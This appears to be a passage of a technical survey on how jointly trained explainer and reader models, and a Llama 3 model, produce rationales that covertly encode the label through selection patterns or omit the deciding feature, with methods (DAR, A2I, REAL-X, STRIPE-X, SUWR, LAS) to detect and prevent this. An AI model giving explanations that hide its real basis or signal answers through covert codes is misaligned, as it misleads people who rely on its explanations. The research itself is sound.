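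**Sharing an encoder.** Folded rationalization (FR) started from the observation that the reader learns faster than the explainer, and so fits poor rationales before the explainer can improve them. In the ordinary design, rationales were best when the reader's learning rate was about a fifth of the explainer's. FR avoids this tuning by giving both models the same encoder, the network that turns each word into a list of numbers representing it in context. Only the small final layers differ. The encoder processes full reviews when selecting words, but only the selected words when predicting labels. In full reviews, full stops carry no information about the label, so the encoder should learn to disregard them, and then the reader can't use them either.

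Liu and colleagues offer a proof that, at the optimum, FR's reader gives the same output for any two rationales made up entirely of uninformative words. One step is weak because they infer that two selections must be the same from the fact that the reader makes the same prediction from both, but different selections can easily lead to the same prediction. They also acknowledge that their theory covers idealised models that fit the data perfectly.

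The experiments are more convincing. FR raised the F1 for aroma from 58.1 to 73.4 and for appearance from 72.3 to 82.8. In the hardest planted-code test it scored 51.0, compared with 8.8 for the ordinary pair, but this was still well below its normal 67.0. We also can't tell from an F1 score whether the first word still signalled the label alongside the real evidence.

**Adding a reader trained on full texts.** In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary pairs on hotel reviews and then gave each reader the complete reviews. For service, accuracy dropped from 96.5% on the rationales to 50.0% on the full texts. For cleanliness, it dropped from 95.5% to 50.5%, because the reader classified every full review as negative. A complete review contains everything in the rationale, so a reader that had learned to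 recognize praise and complaint should have done better.

Across five versions of the service model, trained with different settings, higher accuracy on full texts always came with better rationales. The version with 50.0% accuracy had a rationale F1 of 26.3, and the version with 96.0% accuracy had 38.2.

Their method, DAR (discriminatively aligned rationalization), first trains a separate reader on complete reviews and then freezes it. The explainer has to select words that let both readers predict the label:

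$$H_c\big(Y,\ \text{reader}(Z)\big)\;+\;H_c\big(Y,\ \text{frozen reader}(Z)\big)\;+\;\text{penalties for length and breaks}$$

The frozen reader can't learn a private code, so a rationale that relies on one has a high loss in the second term. DAR's ordinary reader scored 95.5% on full service reviews and 98.0% on full cleanliness reviews, although it had never trained on full reviews. The ordinary pair therefore probably didn't fail merely because full reviews were unfamiliar.

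DAR shares two weaknesses with earlier remedies. The frozen reader may respond oddly to fragments, and the explainer could learn to exploit this. Both readers would also predict correctly from a rationale that contains real evidence plus a code. In the hardest planted-code test, DAR's F1 was 49.7, about the same as FR's.

**Training several explainers.** *MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains three explainers with one reader. The explainers start from different random parameters and learn at different speeds, so that they select different words for longer. If one explainer selects full stops for positive reviews and another selects them for negative reviews, the reader can't use a full stop to predict the sentiment. The reader can still use real evidence, because it has the same meaning whichever explainer selects it.

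The paper also argues that more explainers make a bad start less likely. If each has a better than even chance of starting on the right evidence, a majority of a large enough group will almost certainly do so. But the risk falls slowly. If each explainer has a 60% chance, the risk that most start on the wrong evidence is 40% for one explainer, 35% for three and 27% for nine. If the wrong evidence is easier to find, adding explainers makes a bad start more likely.

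After training, Liu and colleagues keep only the first of the three explainers to save computing time, because all three end up selecting nearly the same words. But explainers that agree this closely could also converge on the same code, and nothing in the method would then discourage it.

The table compares F1 scores for palate from an ordinary start and after the reader had spent 20 epochs on first sentences.

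| Method | Ordinary start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer and reader | 51.0 to 65.5 | 0.6 |
| A2R | 57.4 to 58.0 | 0.6 |
| FR | 67.0 | 52.9 |
| DAR | 66.6 | 59.8 |
| MGR | 66.6 | 64.4 |

The ranges come from different implementations. In the bad-start test, the first two methods selected whole sentences while the other three selected individual words, so the comparison isn't exact. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the three later methods recover from a bad start much more reliably.

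In a fourth approach, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly altered the selected words during training so that the reader also trained on similar rationales. Completely random selections didn't work because they contained too little evidence to learn from. The milder changes improved F1 by up to 6.6 points across six datasets.

### Selection creates its own correlations

In 2025, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* used a simple probability argument to explain how a code can start by accident even when the data contains no misleading clue.

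Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and every one contains a full stop. A review with a full stop is then 50% likely to be positive, the same as any other review in the set. Now suppose the explainer happens to select the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones. Of the 80 reviews whose rationale includes a full stop, 60 are positive, so the full stop is now a useful clue, with a 75% chance that the review is positive, purely because of how the explainer selects.

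In the paper's notation, earlier methods assumed that the rationales reveal P(Y | Z), the probability of the label given the rationale. But the reader learns from P(Y | Z, g), where g is the particular explainer. A pattern that is independent of the label in the reviews can still depend on it once g has selected the rationales.

Liu and colleagues came to this idea by training an explainer only to keep about 10% of each beer review and to avoid breaks in the selected text. It wasn't trained to help the reader, so its selections were close to random. A reader trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy for aroma on the training data, while a reader trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections. Liu and colleagues conclude that the selections contained little real sentiment and that the first reader had learned to use trivial patterns.

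But the 95% did not carry over to new reviews. The reader had probably memorised chance patterns in the training set, and no stable code existed. The experiment does show how readily a reader uses meaningless patterns. In joint training, that readiness can turn a chance pattern into a code that also works on new reviews.

### Searching for the patterns and unlearning them

Their remedy, A2I, trains the attacker described in the previous section, a second selector that tries to make the reader predict the wrong label. For a two-way label, it minimises

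$$H_c\big(1-Y,\ \text{reader}(Z_A)\big)$$

where Z_A is the attacker's selection. The attacker has a limit on length but no penalty for breaks, because trivial patterns are often scattered through the text.

The reader then gets an extra loss term, which is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 50% for the attacker's selection:

$$H_c\big([0.5,\ 0.5],\ \text{reader}(Z_A)\big)$$

Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the original pair. The reader's extra term doesn't affect the attacker, which is still trained to find whatever fools the reader.

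An obvious objection is that the attacker may find real evidence. A negative review might call one thing about the beer "excellent", and the reader would then learn to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens in that case. Let P₁ be how often the explainer selects a positive phrase from positive reviews, and P₂ how often the attacker selects it from negative ones. The reader's best estimate that the phrase means "positive" is

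$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}$$

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this is at least 75%, so the reader still gives the right answer.

The same formula applies to codes. Suppose the explainer selects a full stop from every positive review and the attacker copies it from every negative one. P₁ and P₂ are then both 1, and the reader's confidence is exactly 75%. If "excellent" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, and both selectors pick it whenever it appears, the reader's confidence is about 95%. In theory, then, A2I makes a code less useful to the explainer than good evidence, which gives the explainer a reason to switch. Class-wise rationalization uses similar logic, with a second explainer copying the first one's codes.

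The effect seems to be stronger in practice. With a code that still gave 75% confidence, the attacker would have succeeded nearly every time, rather than only about half the time.

Adding A2I to the ordinary pair raised F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine tests on beer reviews, which covered three aspects and three rationale lengths. On hotel reviews, F1 for service rose from 33.5 to 47.1. When Liu and colleagues added A2I to FR, F1 rose by up to 6.9 points, which suggests that FR's shared encoder had not removed all the misleading patterns. They ran each text experiment with only one random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the consistent improvement makes that unlikely for the results as a whole.

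### Larger language models can do worse

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* compares such networks with BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained on general text before it is adapted to a task. In this comparison, BERT's earlier training did not lead to better rationales. For beer aroma, the ordinary pair's F1 was 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. Three improved methods, including FR, also did worse with BERT, by 11 to 15 points.

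The paper also counts outright failures, in which the reader predicts the right label from a rationale that misses most of the marked evidence and consists largely of punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". The BERT pair failed this way on 47.7% of reviews when such tokens had to make up at least 30% of the rationale. Ordinary English often reaches that percentage, so the 12.4% rate at a 50% threshold is more informative.

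The paper attributes bad rationales to the way BERT represents words. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every word, and by the last layer the representations are so similar that an explainer has trouble telling evidence from filler. The proposed fix uses the model's earlier layers as the explainer and its later layers as the reader, and removes irrelevant words along the way. It improved F1 by up to 17 points over earlier methods that used pretrained models, and by up to 9 points over methods that used recurrent networks.

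The DAR experiments point to another cause. With BERT, the ordinary pair predicted 92.1% of appearance labels correctly, but its F1 was only 20.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that a powerful reader is better at picking up a code because it can detect very small irregularities in the rationales. When they added the frozen full-text reader, F1 rose to 72.8 while accuracy fell only to 89.9%. The explainer still used BERT, so similar word representations can't have been the main obstacle there. DAR still did better with a small recurrent network, reaching an F1 of 79.8.

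BERT is old and small by current standards, but Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which wrote out its rationale instead of passing a mask to a separate reader. After fine-tuning on the labels, it scored an F1 of 60.2 for appearance. The small pair with A2I scored between 57.8 and 76.2, depending on how much text it could keep. Liu and colleagues didn't control the length of Llama's rationales, so this shows only that a larger model didn't have an overwhelming advantage.

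Giving up joint training doesn't guarantee good rationales either. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines two methods for explaining how a classifier predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. One of them, MaRC, searches for masks that preserve the classifier's prediction, favouring those that are also comprehensive and compact. The classifier doesn't adapt to the masks, so it can't learn to infer the answer from their form, but the legal experts still disagreed with the rationales.

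## Single pixels that classify digits, and a formal definition of encoding

The select-then-predict design also works on images and on tables of medical measurements, where the explainer selects features, which are single inputs such as a pixel or a blood-test result. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested several such systems in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. One could identify a handwritten digit from a single pixel.

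### One pixel out of 784

That system was L2X, short for "learning to explain". It trains an explainer and a reader together, and the explainer must choose a fixed number of features that share as much information with the label as possible. Jethani and colleagues also tested INVASE, which lets the number of features vary between inputs and penalises the explainer for each one it keeps. Both methods replace the dropped features with zeros.

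The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images, each 28 by 28 pixels. L2X's reader identified 96.0% of the test digits from one of each image's 784 pixels, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

No single pixel contains that much evidence. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) note that the selected pixel can be part of the black background. The explainer had in effect classified the image and passed on the result through the pixel's position. That position can carry about 9.6 bits, and identifying a digit takes only about 3.3.

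The way researchers tune these systems makes encoding more likely. Jethani and colleagues tried selecting between 1 and 200 pixels with L2X and kept the smallest number that came within 5% of the full network's accuracy. A method that encodes the answer can reach that accuracy with far fewer pixels than one that shows evidence.

### Why one feature is enough

Lemma 1 in the paper explains why the explainer selects a single pixel. Suppose the full input determines the label and there are no more classes than features. If the joint objective penalizes each selected feature, its best solution selects at most one.

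This is because the explainer can assign each class its own feature. For example, it selects feature 3 for every input of class 3, and the reader predicts class 3 whenever it receives feature 3, whatever the feature's value. The prediction loss is then as low as it can be, and selecting more features would only add to the penalty. The explainer can even signal one class by selecting nothing.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training doesn't always reach. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation with so many features. BASE-X, a jointly trained system they built for comparison, came closer to the optimum. It signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none.

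Lemma 2 covers a failure that is harder to notice. In many decisions, one feature, which the paper calls a control flow feature, determines which other features matter. The paper's example is predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die, where the control flow feature is the result of a troponin test, a blood test for heart injury. If the result is abnormal, the heart is probably involved and cardiac imaging is informative. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray is more informative.

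A complete explanation would include both the troponin result and the relevant image. But a jointly trained explainer can leave troponin out if it selects the cardiac image only when troponin is abnormal, because the reader can then infer the blood result from which image it receives. Adding troponin would increase the number of selected features without improving the prediction. By Lemma 2, when each branch of a decision uses its own set of features, the optimum omits any feature that only determines the branch.

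A doctor who saw only the cardiac image would have no reason to suspect that a blood test had determined which image to show.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extend the argument to features that affect the label directly. In one example, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. The explainer can keep the temperature on cold days and replace it with zero on warm ones. The reader learns that a zero means warm weather and predicts sales correctly, although the explanation for every warm day omits the only feature that matters. *Hide&Seek* proves a lower bound on how often an explainer can misidentify important features in this way, and the error rates in its experiments were often close to that bound.

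### A reader that trains on random masks

In all these codes, the reader can learn something from the mask itself because the explainer chose it after processing the input. Jethani and colleagues therefore designed EVAL-X, a test for finished explanations that trains a reader on masks chosen independently of the input.

1. For each training example, flip a fair coin for every feature. Keep the feature on heads and mask it on tails.
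2. Train a new reader to predict the label from the features that remain.
3. Freeze this reader and give it the explainer's selections for new inputs.
4. Measure how well it predicts the labels.

The coin flips are unrelated to the label, so the new reader can lower its loss only by using the values of the features. It is an independent reader because it never trains on the explainer's output. When it receives a single black pixel from L2X, it has not learned to infer the label from the pixel's position.

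REAL-X uses the same kind of reader to train the explainer. Each training step makes two updates:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid x \text{ masked by } r)\big], \qquad r_i \sim \text{fair coin}$$

$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\theta(y \mid x \text{ masked by } s) - \lambda\,\|s\|_0\big], \qquad s \sim \text{explainer}_\beta(x)$$

The first line trains the reader, with parameters θ, on random masks r. The second trains the explainer, with parameters β, to make selections s from which that reader can predict the label. The term ‖s‖₀ is the number of features selected, and λ is the penalty for each. Jethani and colleagues found that finishing the reader's training before starting the explainer's works about as well as training them together.

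Unlike DAR's frozen reader, which trains only on complete texts, REAL-X's reader trains on incomplete inputs, but most of these contain far more than a short explanation does. For a digit, the coin flips keep 392 of the 784 pixels on average, and almost always between 350 and 434. The reader practically never trains on images with only ten pixels, so its predictions for them may be unreliable.

An explainer could exploit such errors. Puli and colleagues give an example with two features that are pure noise. Suppose the reader has learned to treat one as proof of a positive label and the other as proof of a negative one. The explainer can then get a perfect score by selecting the first for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. Ellinson and colleagues also point out that the reader has to handle every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

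### Digits, X-rays and radiologists

Jethani and colleagues first tested REAL-X on artificial data, where they knew which features mattered. Each input had eleven random numbers. The eleventh was a control flow feature because its sign determined which of two formulas produced the label. Each formula used its own group of the other ten numbers.

Across three versions of this task, REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time. L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, INVASE for 38% to 47% and BASE-X for 25% to 35%. Lemma 2 predicts that these three jointly trained systems never select it. The paper attributes their nonzero rates to incomplete training and to L2X's fixed quota, which can let it select a feature it doesn't need.

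Irrelevant features made up 2.6% to 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% of INVASE's. The other systems often omitted the control flow feature, but their EVAL-X accuracy was almost as high as REAL-X's. In the first version of the task, REAL-X scored 68.6%, BASE-X 68.5% and INVASE 66.8%. EVAL-X accuracy is therefore a weak test for this type of encoding.

It was much better at exposing the codes in images. The table shows the percentage of labels that each system's own reader predicted correctly, then the percentage that the EVAL-X reader predicted correctly from the same selections.

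| System | Digits, own reader | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own reader | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |

The X-ray task was to tell normal chests from those with an enlarged heart, using 5,600 images split almost evenly between the two. A network that received complete X-rays reached 78.0%. The EVAL-X reader could do little better than guess from the selections of the three jointly trained systems. The test set had only 300 images, so the differences among those three mean little, but REAL-X's lead over them is far too large to be chance.

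BASE-X uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains its explainer and reader jointly. The gap between them therefore comes from REAL-X's independently trained reader, not better optimisation. REAL-X still lost seven points on the digits when the EVAL-X reader replaced its own, although both readers were trained on random masks. The REAL-X explainer had probably adapted to some of its reader's errors.

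Two radiologists then ranked the four systems' selections for 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. They didn't know which system had produced which selection, and ties were allowed. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, close to the best possible score of 1. BASE-X averaged 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. REAL-X mostly selected areas around the margins of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size. These rankings measure plausibility, but here they are consistent with the EVAL-X results, which also indicated that REAL-X's selections contained the evidence.

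### Filling the gaps with random values

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training and hide the mask instead. Their explainer gives each feature j a weight mⱼ between 0 and 1, and the reader receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

where x̂ⱼ is a random draw from the values that the feature takes in the data. A dropped temperature now looks like some other day's temperature instead of a zero, so the reader can't easily tell that it is missing. The penalty on the weights starts near zero and increases during training, so the pair first learns to predict well and only then to use fewer features.

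The reader can still detect a random value that doesn't fit the other features, such as a temperature of −5 °C on a July date. In principle, the method should draw each replacement from values that are plausible given the selected features, but this is difficult, so the published version draws each feature separately. To spot a replacement, the reader would first have to learn how features normally go together. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

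Even when the mask is hidden, the explainer could encode the label in the values it keeps. Suppose an input includes twenty irrelevant coin flips. The explainer could keep all the heads when the label is positive and all the tails when it is negative. After the other coins are replaced with random flips, about three-quarters would show heads for a positive label and one-quarter for a negative one, so the reader could recover the label by counting. This code needs about ten features, so the penalty would discourage it whenever the real evidence takes fewer.

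### A definition of encoding

Researchers had described all these codes by example. Puli and colleagues looked for a definition that would cover them all. An explanation contains both the values of the selected features and the fact that the explainer selected them. In their definition, an explanation encodes if the selection helps to predict the label once the values are known.

Write e(x) for the mask that the explainer chooses for input x. Let v be one possible selection, such as "pixels 12 and 40", and let x_v be the values of the features in it. The indicator E_v equals 1 if the explainer chose exactly v, and 0 otherwise. The explainer encodes if, with a probability above zero, it produces a selection v with values a for which

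$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a,$$

meaning that the label y and the indicator E_v are dependent even when the values are fixed. An equivalent condition is

$$P(y \mid x_v=a,\ E_v=1)\;\neq\;P(y \mid x_v=a).$$

The right-hand side is what someone can conclude from the values alone, while the left-hand side also uses the fact that the explainer chose to show those values.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label equals x₁ when x₃ is 1, and x₂ when x₃ is 0. The third coin is a control flow feature, like troponin. Suppose the explainer shows only x₁ when x₃ is 1 and only x₂ when x₃ is 0.

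For one input, the explanation is "x₁ = 1". When x₁ is 1, x₃ is also 1 half the time, and the label must then be 1. The other half of the time, the label depends on x₂ and is 1 in half of those cases. The value x₁ = 1 alone therefore gives a 75% chance that the label is 1. But the explainer shows x₁ only when x₃ is 1, so anyone who knows this rule can be certain that the label is 1. The explanation encodes because these two probabilities, 75% and 100%, differ.

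If the explainer also shows x₃, the difference disappears, because "x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1" makes the label certain whether or not the person knows how the explainer works. An explainer that always shows x₁ also doesn't encode. The value of x₁ is weak evidence, but the choice to show it never varies, so that choice reveals nothing about the label.

If an explanation doesn't encode, the two probabilities above are equal, a property Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". A person who knows nothing about the explainer can take the values in the explanation at face value and lose no information about the label. Encoding explanations lack this property and can also be baffling. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, flipping the third coin changes the explanation from "x₂ = 1" to "x₁ = 0" and the label from 1 to 0, even though the third coin appears in neither explanation.

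The definition also covers the single-pixel code. A background pixel is black whatever the digit, so its value gives no information about the digit, but the explainer's choice of that pixel identifies the digit. The definition depends only on the explainer and the data, so an explanation can encode the answer even if no reader has learned the code.

### Scores that reward encoding

Puli and colleagues used their definition to check whether the usual ways of scoring explanations detect encoding. They call an evaluation a weak detector if the explanations with the best possible score never encode, and a strong detector if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does.

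ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", fails even the weak test. It removes the selected features, trains a new model on the rest and gives a high score if that model predicts badly. In the coin example, suppose x₃ is 1 and the explainer selects x₁. The remaining coins are x₂, which is irrelevant in this case, and x₃, which doesn't predict the label without x₁. The new model can only guess, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove the same for a score based on FRESH, which deletes the selected features instead of masking them.

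ROAR can detect a code in positions because the new model learns to use the gap left by the selected pixel and predicts well. But the opposite test, which keeps only the selected features and retrains, would miss the code because the new model would learn it just as L2X's original reader did.

EVAL-X is a weak detector if it uses the average log-probability that its reader gives to the true label. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score on this measure can't encode. This doesn't contradict the finding by Hsia and colleagues that two simple ways of encoding the label achieve optimal EVAL-X scores, because they examined accuracy and a ranking measure, which ignore how confident the reader is. Puli and colleagues confirmed in their own tests that such measures can miss encoding entirely.

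The table shows how the scores differ for four explanations of the coin example. Higher is better in every column, and the last column gives the new score described below.

| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | ROAR (loss after removal) | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X log-probability | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and the coin it points to | no | 0.69 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the coin that x₃ points to | yes | 0.69 | 100% | −0.29 | −4.60 |
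| Always x₁ | no | 0.35 | 75% | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Always x₃ | no | 0.35 | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The encoding explanation scores as high as the complete one on ROAR and on EVAL-X accuracy. Its EVAL-X log-probability is lower because the EVAL-X model assigns only 75% probability to its predicted label when given "x₁ = 1". That log-probability is still higher than those of the two constant explanations, so EVAL-X isn't a strong detector of encoding.

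This matters in practice because people want short explanations. An explainer that may show only one coin can't produce the complete explanation in the first row, and of the remaining explanations, the one that encodes scores highest under EVAL-X.

REAL-X has the same weakness because it trains the explainer on the EVAL-X objective. Puli and colleagues demonstrated this with images made of four patches. The two on the left showed a colour, and the two on the right showed photographs of cats or dogs. If the colour was blue, the upper photograph determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the photograph that determined the label for every image and left out the colour.

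The method never selected the control flow feature here, although it always did in the earlier experiment. There, each selected feature added a penalty, but the number of features had no fixed limit. The independent reader prevents the pair from developing a shared code, but under a tight limit the explainer can still leave out the feature its selection depends on.

### STRIPE-X adds a penalty for encoding

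Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X, the "strongly information-penalized evaluator". It takes the EVAL-X log-probability and subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\,y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

The term φ is the mutual information between the label and the explainer's choice once the values are known, averaged over the explanations. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. The weight α determines the size of the penalty for encoding.

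For the encoding explanation in the coin example, φ is about 0.22. With α = 20, the value used in all the paper's experiments, its score falls from −0.29 to −4.60. The other three explanations have a φ of zero and keep their EVAL-X scores.

Real data doesn't come with known probabilities, so φ has to be estimated. One way to do this works as follows.

1. Run the explainer on many inputs and record its selections.
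2. Train a model to predict whether the explainer would make a particular selection, given only the values of the features in it.
3. Train the same model to make that prediction when it also receives the label.
4. Measure how much the predictions differ. If knowing the label changes the predicted choice, the choice carries information about the label.

The score also gives a threshold for detecting encoding without comparing explanations. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score lower than a reader that ignores the explanation and assigns each label a probability equal to its overall frequency, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. For two equally common labels, the threshold is −0.69.

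On the cat and dog images, the encoding explanation REAL-X found scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for a constant explanation that always showed the lower photograph. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with −0.87 for the encoding explanation and −0.61 for the constant one. An explanation that signalled the label by which colour patch it selected scored −5.95. The complete explanation, with the colour and the right photograph, scored highest, at −0.38.

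The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector shows only that, for any given encoding explanation, a large enough α pushes its score below those of all explanations that don't encode. The weaker the code, the larger α has to be, so no fixed value works for every case. A large α also magnifies estimation errors. At α = 20, an error of 0.02 in φ changes the score by 0.4, which is more than the EVAL-X gap between the complete explanation and the constant one on the animal images.

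### Choosing features one at a time

Restricting what the explainer can process is another way to prevent encoding. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) published nearly the same definition a few months before Puli and colleagues, but called the problem label leakage. They also required that the selection reveal nothing about the values of unselected features. An explainer that chose between x₁ and x₂ according to an irrelevant fourth coin would not be encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, but it would break this second condition because its choice would reveal how the fourth coin landed.

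Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that, to meet both conditions, an explainer must make the probability of each selection depend only on the values of the features it contains. They then tested existing methods on a small problem with ten binary features, where they could calculate the highest accuracy possible without leakage for each explanation length. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

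Their own method, SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), works in rounds.

1. The explainer starts with every feature hidden and selects one or more.
2. It receives their values and decides whether to stop or select more.
3. It repeats this until it stops or reaches a limit, and it can't take back a selection.
4. The reader predicts the label from all the selected features.

Everything the explainer has used is in the explanation, so a hidden feature can't have influenced the choice. In the chest-pain example, the explainer would have to select troponin before it could use the result to decide between the two images.

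Under this definition, the explainer makes its first selection without seeing any of the input, so that selection must follow the same probabilities for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if every combination of feature values can occur and the explainer may select only one feature, its choice can't depend on the input. A one-pixel explanation that adapts to the image therefore always leaks by their standard.

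On the same kind of artificial data that Jethani and colleagues used, SUWR selected the control flow feature every time and at least 97% of all relevant features. On digits and small images of clothing, it was more accurate than REAL-X with the same number of pixels or patches. But it calls the explainer again in each round, which could be slow for large inputs.

Some of SUWR's explanations also look odd. It correctly identified a bag from three small patches on the bag's edges and an empty patch at the top. The guarantee means that the reader used only those patches, but a person might still not find them a convincing reason.

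### A language model that left out the deciding sentence

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3, a language model that had no jointly trained reader. They generated 10,000 short film reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and a second sentence either confirmed these descriptions or reversed them. This sentence was a control flow feature because it determined which adjective described the film.

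The prompt asked Llama 3 to state whether the review was positive or negative and to pick out the words that explained its answer, including all the words it had looked at. If the model had included them all, its explanations wouldn't have encoded.

One review described the day as "resplendent" and the film as "hollow", and its second sentence left the adjectives as they were. Llama 3 gave "hollow" as its explanation. When the second sentence swapped the adjectives, Llama 3 gave "resplendent". For more than 70% of the reviews, its explanation included the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

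The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the threshold of −0.69. Its EVAL-X part was −0.50, which is above the threshold, so only the penalty brought the score below it. The estimated φ was 0.114, about a sixth of the information needed to determine a binary label. The pattern in the selected words supports the same conclusion and does not depend on the choice of α.

The prompt also called for "as few words as possible", which conflicts with the request to include everything. As with REAL-X's one-patch limit, this pressure to be brief may have been enough to make the explainer drop the control flow feature. The experiment used only one model and one prompt, so it can't show how often other language models would do the same.

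Puli and colleagues warn that such explanations could mislead a smaller model trained on them into ignoring the second sentence. Their definition applies only to explanations that select parts of the input. When a model explains itself in its own words, there is no fixed list of features to condition on, and they leave that case to future work.

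## Written explanations and concept scores that give away the label

When a model writes an explanation in its own words, researchers test it for label leakage, which means that a reader can guess the answer from the explanation without seeing the input. Models that explain an image through scores for named concepts, such as "fur" or "tail", have a similar problem. Both kinds of explanation use ordinary words, so a person may not notice when the reader relies on something other than what the words mean.

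### "X implies Y"

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses the pair "A dog running in the surf" and "A dog is at the beach", for which the correct label is entailment. One possible explanation is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." This only joins the two sentences with "indicates", which restates the label, and gives no reason for it, such as the fact that surf breaks on beaches.

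A reader that has learned the template can ignore the rest of the sentence. It would label "blickets imply daxes" as entailment too, without any information about blickets or daxes.

Explanations written by people can also give away the label. *e-SNLI* (2018) collected human explanations for a large set of these items, and a network that received only the explanation predicted the label with 96.83% accuracy. The writers used templates without being told to. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists these templates, including "X implies Y", "X is a type of Y" and "X must be Y".

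Leakage alone doesn't show that an explanation is empty. If one sentence describes a girl and the other a boy, "A girl is not a boy" gives away the label "contradiction" and also gives the reason for it. A useful test has to distinguish giving away the label from giving a reason for it.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score called LAS. It measures how much an explanation helps a reader, which they call a simulator, predict the model's answer.

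1. Train a reader to predict the model's answer from the input and the explanation. Hide one or the other at random during training, so that the reader also learns to use each alone.
2. For each test item, check whether the reader predicts the answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
3. Put an item in the leaking group if the explanation alone was enough, and in the nonleaking group if it wasn't.
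4. Calculate the average gain from adding the explanation to the input within each group, then average the two results.

Write x for the input, ŷ for the model's answer and ê for its explanation. The symbol 𝟙[ŷ | x, ê] equals 1 if the reader predicts the answer correctly from x and ê, and 0 otherwise. With k = 1 for the leaking group, k = 0 for the other, and n_k for the number of items in group k,

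$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\big),\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

Suppose a test has 100 items and 80 of the explanations leak.

| Group | Items | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 points |
| Nonleaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

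Overall, the reader's accuracy rises from 72% to 90%, so the explanations seem to add 18 points. LAS is only (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points, because it gives the small group of misleading explanations the same weight as the large group of leaking ones.

Hase and colleagues estimated with their reader that human explanations leaked the label for about 97% of the language-inference items and 85% of the items in a commonsense quiz. They don't treat leakage as a fault in itself, and LAS still gives credit for gains in the leaking group. But when 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score, which makes it noisy, and if all explanations leak, the score is undefined.

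One model wrote its explanations after choosing its answers. The reader predicted 99.97% of the language-inference answers from those explanations, but the model's leakage-adjusted score (LAS) was only 4.3, with a margin of error of 4.1. Human explanations also scored 4.3 on that task, and 14.7 on the quiz.

Human ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. When crowd workers rated the quality of explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer.

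### Training against leakage

Hase and colleagues also trained the explainer and the reader together. The explainer was a language model that answered the question and wrote an explanation. Besides learning from human explanations, it had to minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_i\Big(\alpha\log p(\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i)-(1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y_i\mid \hat e_i)\Big)$$

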